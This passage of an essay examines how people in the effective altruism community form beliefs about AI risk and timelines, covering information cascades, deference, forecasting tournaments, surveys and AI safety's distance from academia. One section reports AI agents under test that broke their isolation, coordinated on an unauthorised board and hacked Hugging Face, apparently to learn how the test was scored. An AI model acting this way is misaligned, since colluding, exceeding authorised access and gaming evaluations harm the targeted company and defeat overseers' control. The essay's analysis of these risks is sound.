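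Few respondents named Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, or the large surveys of AI researchers. Clarke was glad, because many researchers had given inconsistent answers in those surveys and forecasting AGI isn't their job. Geoffrey Miller, a commenter on the 2022 post, saw a danger in this, which he called "anti-deference". If nobody in AI safety takes a sceptic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus seriously, members may respond to his doubts by expecting AGI even sooner, which would be echo-chamber behaviour in Nguyen's sense.

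Nobody seems to have repeated the survey, but Cotra's own habits have changed. Around the start of 2025 she was deferring heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and to engineers there and at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. She had expected new tests for AI agents to remain challenging for two or three years, but AI systems were improving on them about twice as fast as she had expected. She thought these engineers understood the theoretical arguments as well as she did and had far more practice with the best current systems. She trusted employees of AI companies less because some had previously predicted AGI too early.

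Cotra has since joined METR herself. Rob Wiblin, introducing her on his podcast, called her one of the most respected commentators on where AI is going and said she had placed third among 413 people who forecast AI developments. People who adopt her dates today are partly adopting Greenblatt's, and may not have heard of him.

### How sensible people copy a mistake

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published what became the standard model of an information cascade. Suppose 101 people say in turn whether AGI will arrive before or after 2040. Each has a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. Each hears all the earlier answers, but not the evidence behind them. If the earlier answers and a person's own evidence balance out, that person goes with their own evidence.

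The first person says what her evidence suggests. If the second person's evidence agrees with her answer, he repeats her answer. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he goes with his own. Either way, the others can tell from his answer what evidence he had.

Suppose that the first two people both said "before 2040" and that the third person's evidence points to "after". She reasons that two pieces of evidence outweigh her one, so she says "before". But she would have said "before" whatever her evidence was, so the fourth person learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him. In general, once one answer leads by two, everyone who follows copies it.

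If people speak in pairs, the chance that both have correct evidence is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and the chance that both have misleading evidence is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. The other 4/9 of the time they disagree, which leaves a tie, and the next pair starts over. The group is therefore four times as likely to settle on the right answer as on the wrong one, so it copies the wrong answer one time in five. About 80% of the time, the copying begins by the time four people have spoken, and the other 97 never share their evidence.

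The same 101 people would do far better if they wrote down their answers separately and took a vote.

| How the answer is reached | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 33% |
| Majority of 5 independent people | 21% |
| 101 people in sequence, hearing earlier answers | 20% |
| Majority of 7 independent people | 17% |
| Majority of 101 independent people | 0.03% |

Agreement among 101 people in the sequence is about as strong evidence as a vote among five or six people who judged independently. Nobody in the sequence behaved foolishly, because the third person was more likely to be right if she ignored her own evidence.

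The sequence can also make people far too confident. In this example, each piece of evidence doubles the odds in favour of an answer. Someone who understands that only the first two answers carried information will put the odds at 4 to 1, while a newcomer who hears ten people agree and assumes that each investigated the question independently will put them at 1,024 to 1.

Cascades also occur among real people. A commenter on Clarke's post quoted the economists Anderson and Holt, who found in 1998 that cascades develop consistently in the laboratory. Some of their groups started with misleading evidence and stayed wrong even after better evidence turned up.

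### What changes when people publish their reasons

The model describes people who tell each other their forecast dates without their reasons, as many do in conversation. But EA Forum and LessWrong users also publish long explanations of their forecasts, and several of the model's assumptions fail when they do.

Most importantly, readers can check the evidence itself. In 2025, Kokotajlo and several co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and a pseudonymous critic called titotal examined the forecasting model behind its dates. The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they wrote that the main correction would have pushed back their median date for a superhuman AI programmer by about nine months. Nobody could have found the mistake in a pure cascade, where people see others' conclusions but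 not the calculations behind them.

People in the model also speak once and get no further news. Real forecasters revise their dates as AI systems improve, and some of them publish evidence against their own revisions. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, for instance, includes a section on evidence against shorter timelines from the same period. (SWE stands for software engineering.) Real people can also give any date, so someone who moves from 2045 to 2041 after talking to Cotra still reveals something about their earlier view.

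The field's leading forecasters still disagree about timelines, which they would not if they had simply copied one another. *AI Timelines* (Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, 2023) records a three-hour written discussion of when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13, and Erdil's 40. Each had already spent at least hundreds of hours on the question.

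But they weren't independent in the way the 101 voters are. Kokotajlo called Cotra's model, with later additions by others, "basically my starting point". In 2020 he had compared about half a dozen approaches, including polls of AI scientists and trends in economic growth, and thought the others were worse. He reached an earlier date than Cotra mainly because he thought AI systems would need much less computing power for training. Erdil gave the general approach a 50% chance of capturing most of what mattered, and said he would roughly agree with Cotra if he were sure of it. If forecasting from computing power is a mistake, the two most influential people in Clarke's survey after the respondents themselves probably both made it, despite giving different dates.

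Publishing reasons also doesn't guarantee that readers use them. The commenter who quoted Anderson and Holt argued that when someone gives a technical reason for an AI timeline, listeners may think the reason convinced them when they actually trusted the speaker. Clarke admitted doing this a lot. Listeners also hear a skewed selection of reasons, because people who find the case for AI risk weak seldom become experts on it. The commenter compared this with philosophy, where about 70% of specialists in religion accept or lean towards belief in God, against 16% of all philosophers surveyed.

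In other ways, the model idealizes real communities. Its members all have separate evidence, but students on the same introductory course have read the same articles. Members also gain nothing by agreeing, while some newcomers hope for a job or a grant. Finally, members know the order in which everyone spoke, whereas a student at her first retreat can't tell who convinced whom.

### Whether newcomers should form their own views

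Nanda, then a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wasn't convinced that newcomers need inside views to hold true beliefs. He thought it wasn't hard to find people who were smarter than him and had thought about a problem for longer, and to average what several of them believed. He happily did this for the risk of engineered pandemics.

For AI timelines, averaging works less well than he suggests. Someone who averages Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano may be counting much the same argument three times. Their forecasts can also change. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2052, and three years later her median for the automation of remote work was about 2036. The two forecasts don't measure quite the same thing, but a student who had memorised "2052" without the reasoning would have had no way to notice that it was out of date.

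Nanda did see other uses for an inside view. The most important to him personally was motivation, because he finds it hard to work on something he doesn't believe in. He also thought it helps with research, and imagined ten good researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer trying to be accurate should give each a 10% chance of being right, but she will get much more done if she picks one and fully adopts that person's approach, even though it is probably wrong. A student who talks confidently about a research programme may therefore have chosen it as a reasonable bet, and her confidence is weak evidence of how likely she thinks it is to be true.

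The group benefits too, because a newcomer who thinks for herself may notice a flaw that everyone else has missed. Nanda thought this was a legitimate reason to form an inside view but wouldn't spend more than 5% of his effort on it. He compared forming an inside view to a doctorate, which takes years on a narrower topic than whether AGI is an existential risk. In the meantime, he told newcomers to choose their experts carefully and ask whether an expert would find out if she was wrong. Mathematicians find out when a proof fails, but forecasters of AGI may wait decades. Short-term results don't yet separate the forecasters very well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as the rest.

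In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), Buck Shlegeris was also happy for people to act on arguments they hadn't fully checked, as long as they knew which parts they hadn't checked. Shlegeris, who later led Redwood Research, had first accepted AI safety on the argument that superintelligence would be a big deal and nobody knew how to give it a good goal. He later realized that this argument skipped several questions, such as whether anyone could do useful safety work before knowing what technology AGI would use. He thought these questions had good answers, but he hadn't known at first that the argument needed them.

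Shlegeris took the idea from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician who hasn't yet proved one step can type "sorry" in its place, and Lean will assume that step and check the rest. Shlegeris wanted people to know where the "sorrys" were in their own arguments. A student who expects AGI by 2040 might write that computing power will keep getting cheaper, that more of it will be enough to produce AGI, and that Cotra has correctly estimated how much is enough. She may have looked at price trends for the first claim, have only a rough idea about the second, and have put "sorry" for the third. She can still expect AGI by 2040, but if a critic attacks Cotra's estimate, she will know that her date depended on it. Shlegeris warned that people without such a list repeat an argument where it isn't relevant and don't notice when someone refutes it.

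He also described two ways a community can get this wrong. In one, people are embarrassed to say that they don't follow the standard arguments, so nobody finds the holes, and careful newcomers leave when they notice that members can't explain their beliefs. In the other, people look down on anyone who believes something on trust, even someone who runs an office and has no time to study AI. He had the impression that student groups in 2020 were less sceptical than his Stanford group had been in 2015, when members disagreed so much about causes that they couldn't all be right.

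Ngo, who later designed the course that Hyvärinen took, objected to Shlegeris's assumption that people generally have better opinions the longer they have been in EA. Ngo pointed out that the assumption fails on any question where EA is systematically wrong, and that members wouldn't notice because they would share the mistake. If AI risk isn't a big deal, people's opinions about it get worse the longer they stay. He also thought it odd to discuss deference while considering only experts inside the movement.

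Soon after FTX collapsed, Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Oxford, told effective altruists to put little trust in the movement's consensus on practical questions about people and institutions, such as how much experience matters in hiring. He argued that on such questions, a large group of people trying about as hard as you are is more likely to be right than you are. He thought a small group could reasonably depart from common opinion on philosophical questions, and he put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Questions about AI timelines fall somewhere between the practical and the philosophical.

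Cohen also described how an unproven claim about AI becomes accepted. Someone writes a blog post that makes the claim intuitive, and researchers agree that it is worth looking into. Once enough people say this, others assume the claim is probably plausible, and researchers soon do work that takes it for granted. He noted that a false claim could become accepted in the same way, since people can always find an intuition to support it.

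A newcomer can't look into everything these writers want checked. Someone replying to *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* suggested choosing questions by how important they are, how long it would take to get a more reliable answer, and whether a different answer would change what the newcomer does. By that standard, timelines are worth studying for a student deciding whether to leave university this year, but not for a volunteer who books rooms for the group.

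### Reporting two beliefs

Nanda distinguishes what he believes "by my own lights", based on his own intuitions and models, from what he believes all things considered, after taking other people's views into account. He uses his all-things-considered beliefs for big decisions because he expects them to be more accurate, and he tries to tell others which kind of belief he is sharing. Otherwise, he explains, he might work on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob, who has some doubts about Alice, would then see two people who believe in it and work on it even harder. Charlie would see three believers, although only Alice had judged the question for herself.

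Suppose a student's own reading suggests 2060, but she trusts Cotra's estimate of 2040 more and plans her career around it. If she tells a friend only "2040", it sounds to him like a second opinion that supports Cotra's. She can avoid this by giving both dates and explaining why they differ, so that he learns her own estimate and counts Cotra's only once.

In the cascade model, this solves the problem while still letting everyone act on the answer they think is more likely. The third person would say that her own evidence pointed to "after 2040" but that she was answering "before" because of the first two. The fourth person would then have three pieces of evidence to add to his own. The last person in line could weigh all 101 pieces and would be about as accurate as the majority vote.

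Clarke suggested things that people who haven't studied AI timelines could say about their views. They could say that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and got 2030, but don't know whether they accept all its assumptions. They could also say that they just defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most, or that they have no view and don't know whom to defer to. Some experienced forecasters now report their timelines in a similar way. One contributor to the discussion of *Broad Timelines* gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated in under five years, and added that deferring to other experts didn't lengthen that timeline much.

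A newcomer finds it harder to say that she has no view, particularly if, like Hyvärinen, she has learned to sound as though she has one. She may also not know which of her beliefs are really hers. Nanda's explanation of why AGI is dangerous grew much more detailed as he learned about the field, but he says it still relies on many claims he takes on trust, including that AGI will come at all. One reader of Clarke's survey results thought they might have claimed an inside view in the survey, but couldn't remember. They wrote that at the time they were really confused, disagreed with some of other people's methods, and had picked up beliefs from the people around them. Even when they seemed to have a view of their own, it was heavily influenced by Cotra's estimate of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years.

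## Tests of whether argument changes beliefs about AI risk

Most of the evidence on how people come to believe in AI risk comes from what they remember afterwards. A few researchers have instead asked people about their beliefs before and after they argued or read about the subject. Others have surveyed the same people years apart.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. AI specialists gave a much higher probability that AI would cause human extinction this century than did superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Neither group persuaded the other much. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never encountered the arguments before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen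 other questions.

By then FRI had run a more demanding test on AI alone, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The eleven worried participants were all specialists, recommended by other effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

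The participants spent eight weeks in spring 2023 reading background material, making forecasts, and debating online and by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, compared with about 25 hours for an introductory fellowship.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this strictly, as extinction or a collapse so deep that for a million years either the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant from 25% to 20%. The debate doesn't fully explain even that small drop, because three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

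Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides hadn't tried hard enough or had misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. But the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that human survival requires many things to go right, as a reader pointed out in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*.

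In other fields, scholars who work with their opponents don't often convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in such projects reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

FRI chose people because they already held firm and opposite views, so its result is weak evidence of how a student who has no view yet would respond. A retreat of a few days convinced Banerjee about AI safety, while 80 hours of reading and debate barely changed the sceptics' views. Banerjee had less knowledge with which to question what he heard, but he was also surrounded by people whose approval he wanted, whereas the sceptics argued with strangers online.

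### What would have changed their minds

FRI asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions that events would probably settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. Suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two figures must average 25%, because if she expected her estimate to fall on average, she should have lowered it already.

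One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would show by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Theoretical arguments generally hadn't persuaded the sceptics, but a demonstration would have moved them. The worried group would have become somewhat less worried if years passed without one.

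Most of the disagreement therefore concerned things that nobody will know by 2030. Both groups thought there was a roughly 90% chance that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm, such as halving the population, within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

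The two groups also reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after a more intelligent species, ours, arrived. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One commenter defended this by saying that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who expects more of the same. Another agreed but thought this didn't make long arguments any more reliable. He wrote that if an argument fails to persuade people selected for their forecasting record, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. He added that AI safety researchers have a personal stake, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

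For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could reflect simple conformity. Rosenberg and colleagues thought it more likely that participants would see a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence, but the study couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Do sceptical experts know the arguments?

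If people doubt AI risk only because they haven't heard the case for it, explaining it should persuade them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for signs of this among people who work on AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

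The respondents' opinions fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AI systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People in the other saw AI as an agent that might escape control. They tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. Many people didn't fit neatly into either cluster. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth apparently believed both.

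Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. "Instrumental convergence", the idea that power and survival are useful for almost any goal, is central to Carlsmith's argument, but 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. People who knew such terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

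Field concluded that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That may be true of some people, but worry may also lead people to read about AI safety, and safety researchers learn the terms at work. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also fairly weak, at −0.23, so differences in one account for about 5% of the variation in the other.

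Some sceptics had specific objections that a glossary wouldn't resolve. One respondent complained that the text Field gave them extrapolated naively from a graph. By the same logic, the respondent wrote, engineers would eventually build transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than any atom.

The survey measured whether people thought they knew certain terms, not whether they understood the ideas. Most respondents barely knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some of them must have had roughly the right idea without knowing the term. A newcomer who learned the term at a retreat may still not understand the idea.

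Field also ran a small experiment. Each respondent rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about technology: one by Russell, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Afterwards people were slightly more worried, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, and the reading took less than five minutes. An experiment of that size could have detected only a large effect, so it rules out little more than a large change in belief after five minutes of reading.

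### Why committed members worry more

In the 2024 EA Survey, the latest with results on causes, highly engaged members rated AI risks, animal welfare and building the EA movement more highly than less engaged members did, while the less engaged gave higher ratings to climate change and global health. The less engaged wanted 45.8% of the movement's resources to go to causes that help people in the near term, compared with 29.6% among the highly engaged. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2026) calls engagement by far the strongest predictor of what members prioritise. In 2022, according to *EA Survey cause prioritization*, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause, compared with 26% of the less engaged.

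Animal welfare shows the same pattern, so repeated talk about AI can't be the whole explanation. But agreement among members could have at least three causes: they find the arguments convincing, they go along with the people around them, or those who disagree leave.

If unworried members leave at a higher rate, the share of a group that worries about AI can rise a lot without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 students join a group, and 30 of them are worried about AI. Two years later, 24 of the worried students and 28 of the other 70 remain. The share who are worried has risen from 30% to 46%, and a visitor would probably assume that the group had persuaded people.

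| Explanation | Do individuals change their views? | Who leaves? | What would support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Yes, after meeting particular arguments | Sceptics and believers at similar rates | Members can explain the arguments and respond when someone refutes one |
| Conformity | Yes, in step with their friends | Sceptics and believers at similar rates | Members give different answers in private, or change back after moving away |
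| Departure | No | Mostly people who were sceptical at the start | Members who stay held the same views when they joined |

Persuasion, conformity and the departure of people who disagree could all shape beliefs in the same group. To measure these effects, researchers would need to question everyone at the first session of an introductory course, including those who never return. They could ask each person to estimate the risk, explain the estimate and give the best objection to it, then repeat the questions privately after six months and two years. Randomly chosen groups could discuss the sceptical readings before the alarming ones. If the order changed what people believed two years later, they probably hadn't weighed the arguments only on their merits. Even then, it would be hard to distinguish persuasion from conformity in a member who sincerely trusts her friends' judgement.

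Nobody seems to have tested whether argument changes beliefs about AI risk, but Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, matched the responses of 184 people who took the EA Survey in both 2015 and 2017. Between the two surveys, 36 of them came to see AI as a top or near-top priority and seven stopped seeing it that way. Nine came to see global poverty that way, and 17 stopped. This is the best evidence that individual members change their minds, since members leaving can't explain changes among people who answered both times.

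The study doesn't show why people changed their views. Outside events may have influenced them, such as the program AlphaGo beating one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The study also left out everyone who answered the survey only once. If another 29 people had lost interest in AI and stopped answering, as many people would have moved away from AI as toward it.

Later surveys asked members to recall their earlier views. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining, and 54% of these, or nearly a quarter of all respondents, had moved towards reducing existential risks or improving the long-term future. By 2020, people in their first year of EA were much more favourable to longtermist causes than first-year members had been in 2015, so the movement was also partly recruiting people who already agreed.

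Departures are harder to study. *EA Survey 2018 Series* estimates that between 16% and 74% of members remain after four or five years, depending on the method. Rethink Priorities' survey of members after the FTX collapse found that 39% had become less engaged over the past year. Members complained of too much emphasis on AI and existential risk, but also of poor leadership and a lack of diversity. Rethink Priorities' *Engagement* explains that its analysts could separate changes of mind from departures only by linking people's answers across years. Few respondents share their email addresses, and the average person can be followed over only 1.3 surveys.

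Interviews give some evidence against simple copying, at least among experts. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked them not to defer to others' views. All took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, but they disagreed more than he had expected. Seven thought the first human-level AI would resemble existing language models, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted the standard story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two rejected it. People who had only copied each other would probably have agreed on more of the details. But some of the experts said the field was too insular and had too little independent thought.

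### How the forecasts have held up

The claims that newcomers repeat may still be good predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament offers a way to check, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on four measures of AI progress, specialists gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened and superforecasters gave 9.7%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

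The specialists, who were also more worried about extinction, were therefore less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, though they didn't expect these results either. But across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than there turned out to be, and the specialists were further off on both. For carbon capture, specialists predicted 0.60 million tonnes of CO₂ a year by 2024, superforecasters predicted 0.32, and the actual figure was 0.01. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, perhaps because people who expect little from a technology seldom make a career of it. That would help explain why they did better than superforecasters on AI but worse on these climate technologies.

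In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so doing well on the mathematics question is little reason to trust someone's view on human extinction.

The experts weren't all effective altruists, so this tests the movement's forecasts only indirectly. Its best-known forecasters still expect AGI much sooner than wider panels do. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), FRI reported median dates of 2050 from its expert panel and 2047 from superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives this century. FRI defined AGI as a system better than a top-10% professional at every mainly non-physical job. In 2023, Kokotajlo's and Cotra's median dates for automating remote work, a similar but not identical standard, were about 2027 and 2036.

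Nobody can score those dates yet. But FRI said in another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The evidence on speed so far favours the people who expected AI to improve quickly.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents took part in the test. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

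This supports the narrow claim that AI agents can go beyond what their operators have authorised and can cooperate in doing so. EA writers had warned of this for years, when many people considered it science fiction. The behaviour also fits the idea of instrumental convergence, because the agents' apparent goal of doing well on a test was enough to produce it without any hatred or desire to rule the world.

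The incident doesn't establish that an AGI will inevitably seize power. About 500 agents in the same test didn't join the attack. METR's explanation involves a limited aim and doesn't imply that the agents would have gone on to seek control over people. OpenAI was also able to act against them. A break-in at one company is far less severe than the trillion-dollar disaster and permanent loss of control in Carlsmith's argument.

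But the incident is only partly reassuring about human control. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until the 20th (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). A reader of Carlsmith might therefore raise her estimate of the probability that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways, and perhaps become less confident that developers will notice in time, while barely changing her estimates for the final steps of the argument.

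The break-in is the kind of real-world demonstration that FRI's sceptics said would shift their views, though it doesn't match their crux, which was about an AI copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would show whether events had changed their beliefs when argument had not.

A successful prediction is some evidence that a group reasons well, because bad reasoning is less likely to produce one. It also gives newcomers a better reason to defer to the people who made it. But if a hundred members only repeated one researcher's prediction, it should count as one success. Scoring the group fairly would also require a list of its predictions, written down in advance and including those that failed.

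One could test whether a member understood the prediction by asking her why the agents broke into Hugging Face. If she knows only that an AGI is going to seize all the power, she will probably say that they wanted power. A member who has worked through the argument could explain how a system that optimizes only for its test score might attack a company. She could also say what would make such an attack less likely, such as ensuring that a break-in would reveal nothing useful about how the agents are scored.

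## AI safety research and its distance from academia

A newcomer who wants to know why an AI system might attack a company will probably read research from an AI company or a non-profit rather than a university. Many of these researchers trained in the field's own programmes, take grants from donors who share their worries, and publish on the field's own forums. If they all share a mistake, she might not find it even by checking every source they cite.

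### Why the field built its own institutions

For years, universities offered little to people who wanted to study the dangers of advanced AI. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how AI models work internally, compares academics' suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

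Universities also couldn't afford to train a leading model, which in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies keep their best models closed to outsiders. Many researchers therefore feel they have to work in industry, although some company employees say they get little more access than academics do.

Academic publishing can also be too slow for AI safety researchers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which in his field is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers at all. That is reasonable if AGI is two years away, but it also gives people who believe AGI is near a reason to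 skip the outside review that might show them they are wrong.

AI safety researchers have set up their own system for training, research and publishing outside academia. The MATS programme pairs beginners with experienced mentors. Applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo give researchers some of the freedom of a university without the teaching. On LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, researchers can publish results as soon as they have them. Anyone can read them for free, and the discussion that follows is often quicker and more detailed than a journal would provide.

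AI safety researchers outside academia gave up regular criticism from strangers. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher needs "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment for a living isn't enough. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen people for a new research team, told Transformer that taking someone he knew was much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons non-academic researchers usually gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, or they were busy and nobody wanted to. The first reason comes close to describing an epistemic bubble.

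This distance has caused some practical problems. Many young researchers have taken up mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Specialists in language processing complain that these newcomers ignore academic conferences and journals and so keep rediscovering existing methods.

Transformer also quotes a group of scientists who worry about research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its operators. They compare it to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped apes could learn language read too much into the animals' behavior. They note that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers on scheming, and that these authors already expected dangerous AI soon. The scientists want better evidence for the risk because they take it seriously.

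### How ideas spread, according to Ahmed

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and politics, began researching this system with four colleagues in 2022, when Bankman-Fried was funding it. She says in Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that she had kept meeting a tight-knit group of people with these interests at events around Berkeley. She wanted to see what sudden funding would do for them. The team's paper, "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday.

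They started with the list of grants from FTX's charitable fund and the 80,000 Hours website, as Ahmed explains in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. From there they described four ways the community spreads its ideas and sustains itself.

- **Career advice and forums.** 80,000 Hours rates problems by how important, solvable and neglected they are. Its job board sends people to AI companies, and even to the British government. The forums give them somewhere to talk about their worries without embarrassment.
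- **Forecasting.** Forecasts turn a worry into a date or a percentage that outsiders can quote. Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer went round the room at one of his meetings on AI asking people for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe.
- **Research papers.** People post work on the forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it.
- **Prize competitions.** Sponsors pay people, including outsiders, to work on questions that the sponsors have chosen.

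Forecasting, careers advice and research support one another. A forecast may persuade a student to change careers, and an adviser may then direct her to a company where she writes a paper that the next forecaster cites. But criticism, such as titotal's critique of the AI 2027 forecast, can spread through the same channels.

The paper describes a culture but doesn't measure how many people accept the culture's ideas or what happens to those who reject them. It has no comparison group either. Medicine also has careers advisers, conferences and prizes, so showing that AI safety is unusually closed would require studying several fields in the same way.

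Ahmed's remarks on disclosure are more damaging. When she presented the paper at Princeton, the philosopher Molly Crockett asked whether people in this community say who funds them, as researchers with tobacco money have to. Ahmed said she and her colleagues had seen the opposite. For example, some forum users suggested not mentioning that a project was connected to EA. She also said some computer science professors had used FTX money to take a semester off teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant. A reader who doesn't know that one donor paid for two papers may take them for independent evidence.

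Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed very earnest, and not all of them considered themselves effective altruists. Some people she met wore EA clothing but told her they just liked the community. Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025) announced a talk she gave that year on the rise of an "epistemic monoculture" in AI safety. That term seems too strong, given how much the experts McLean interviewed disagreed with one another.

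The paper got little response from the people it described. Someone shared its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, where the three comments were all about readability. One reader couldn't find the main point and asked for shorter paragraphs, and the person who shared it explained that they hadn't written it. Nobody discussed whether the description was accurate. Members of an echo chamber would more likely have attacked the authors' motives, so this looks more like indifference, though three comments are very weak evidence.

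### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the distance between AI safety and the closest academic field, AI ethics. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harm that AI systems already cause, such as wrongful arrests due to face recognition errors. Many of them think talk of extinction draws money and attention away from such harm.

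The study began with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. A keyword search and a language model identified 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. Of these, about 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and fewer than 10% both.

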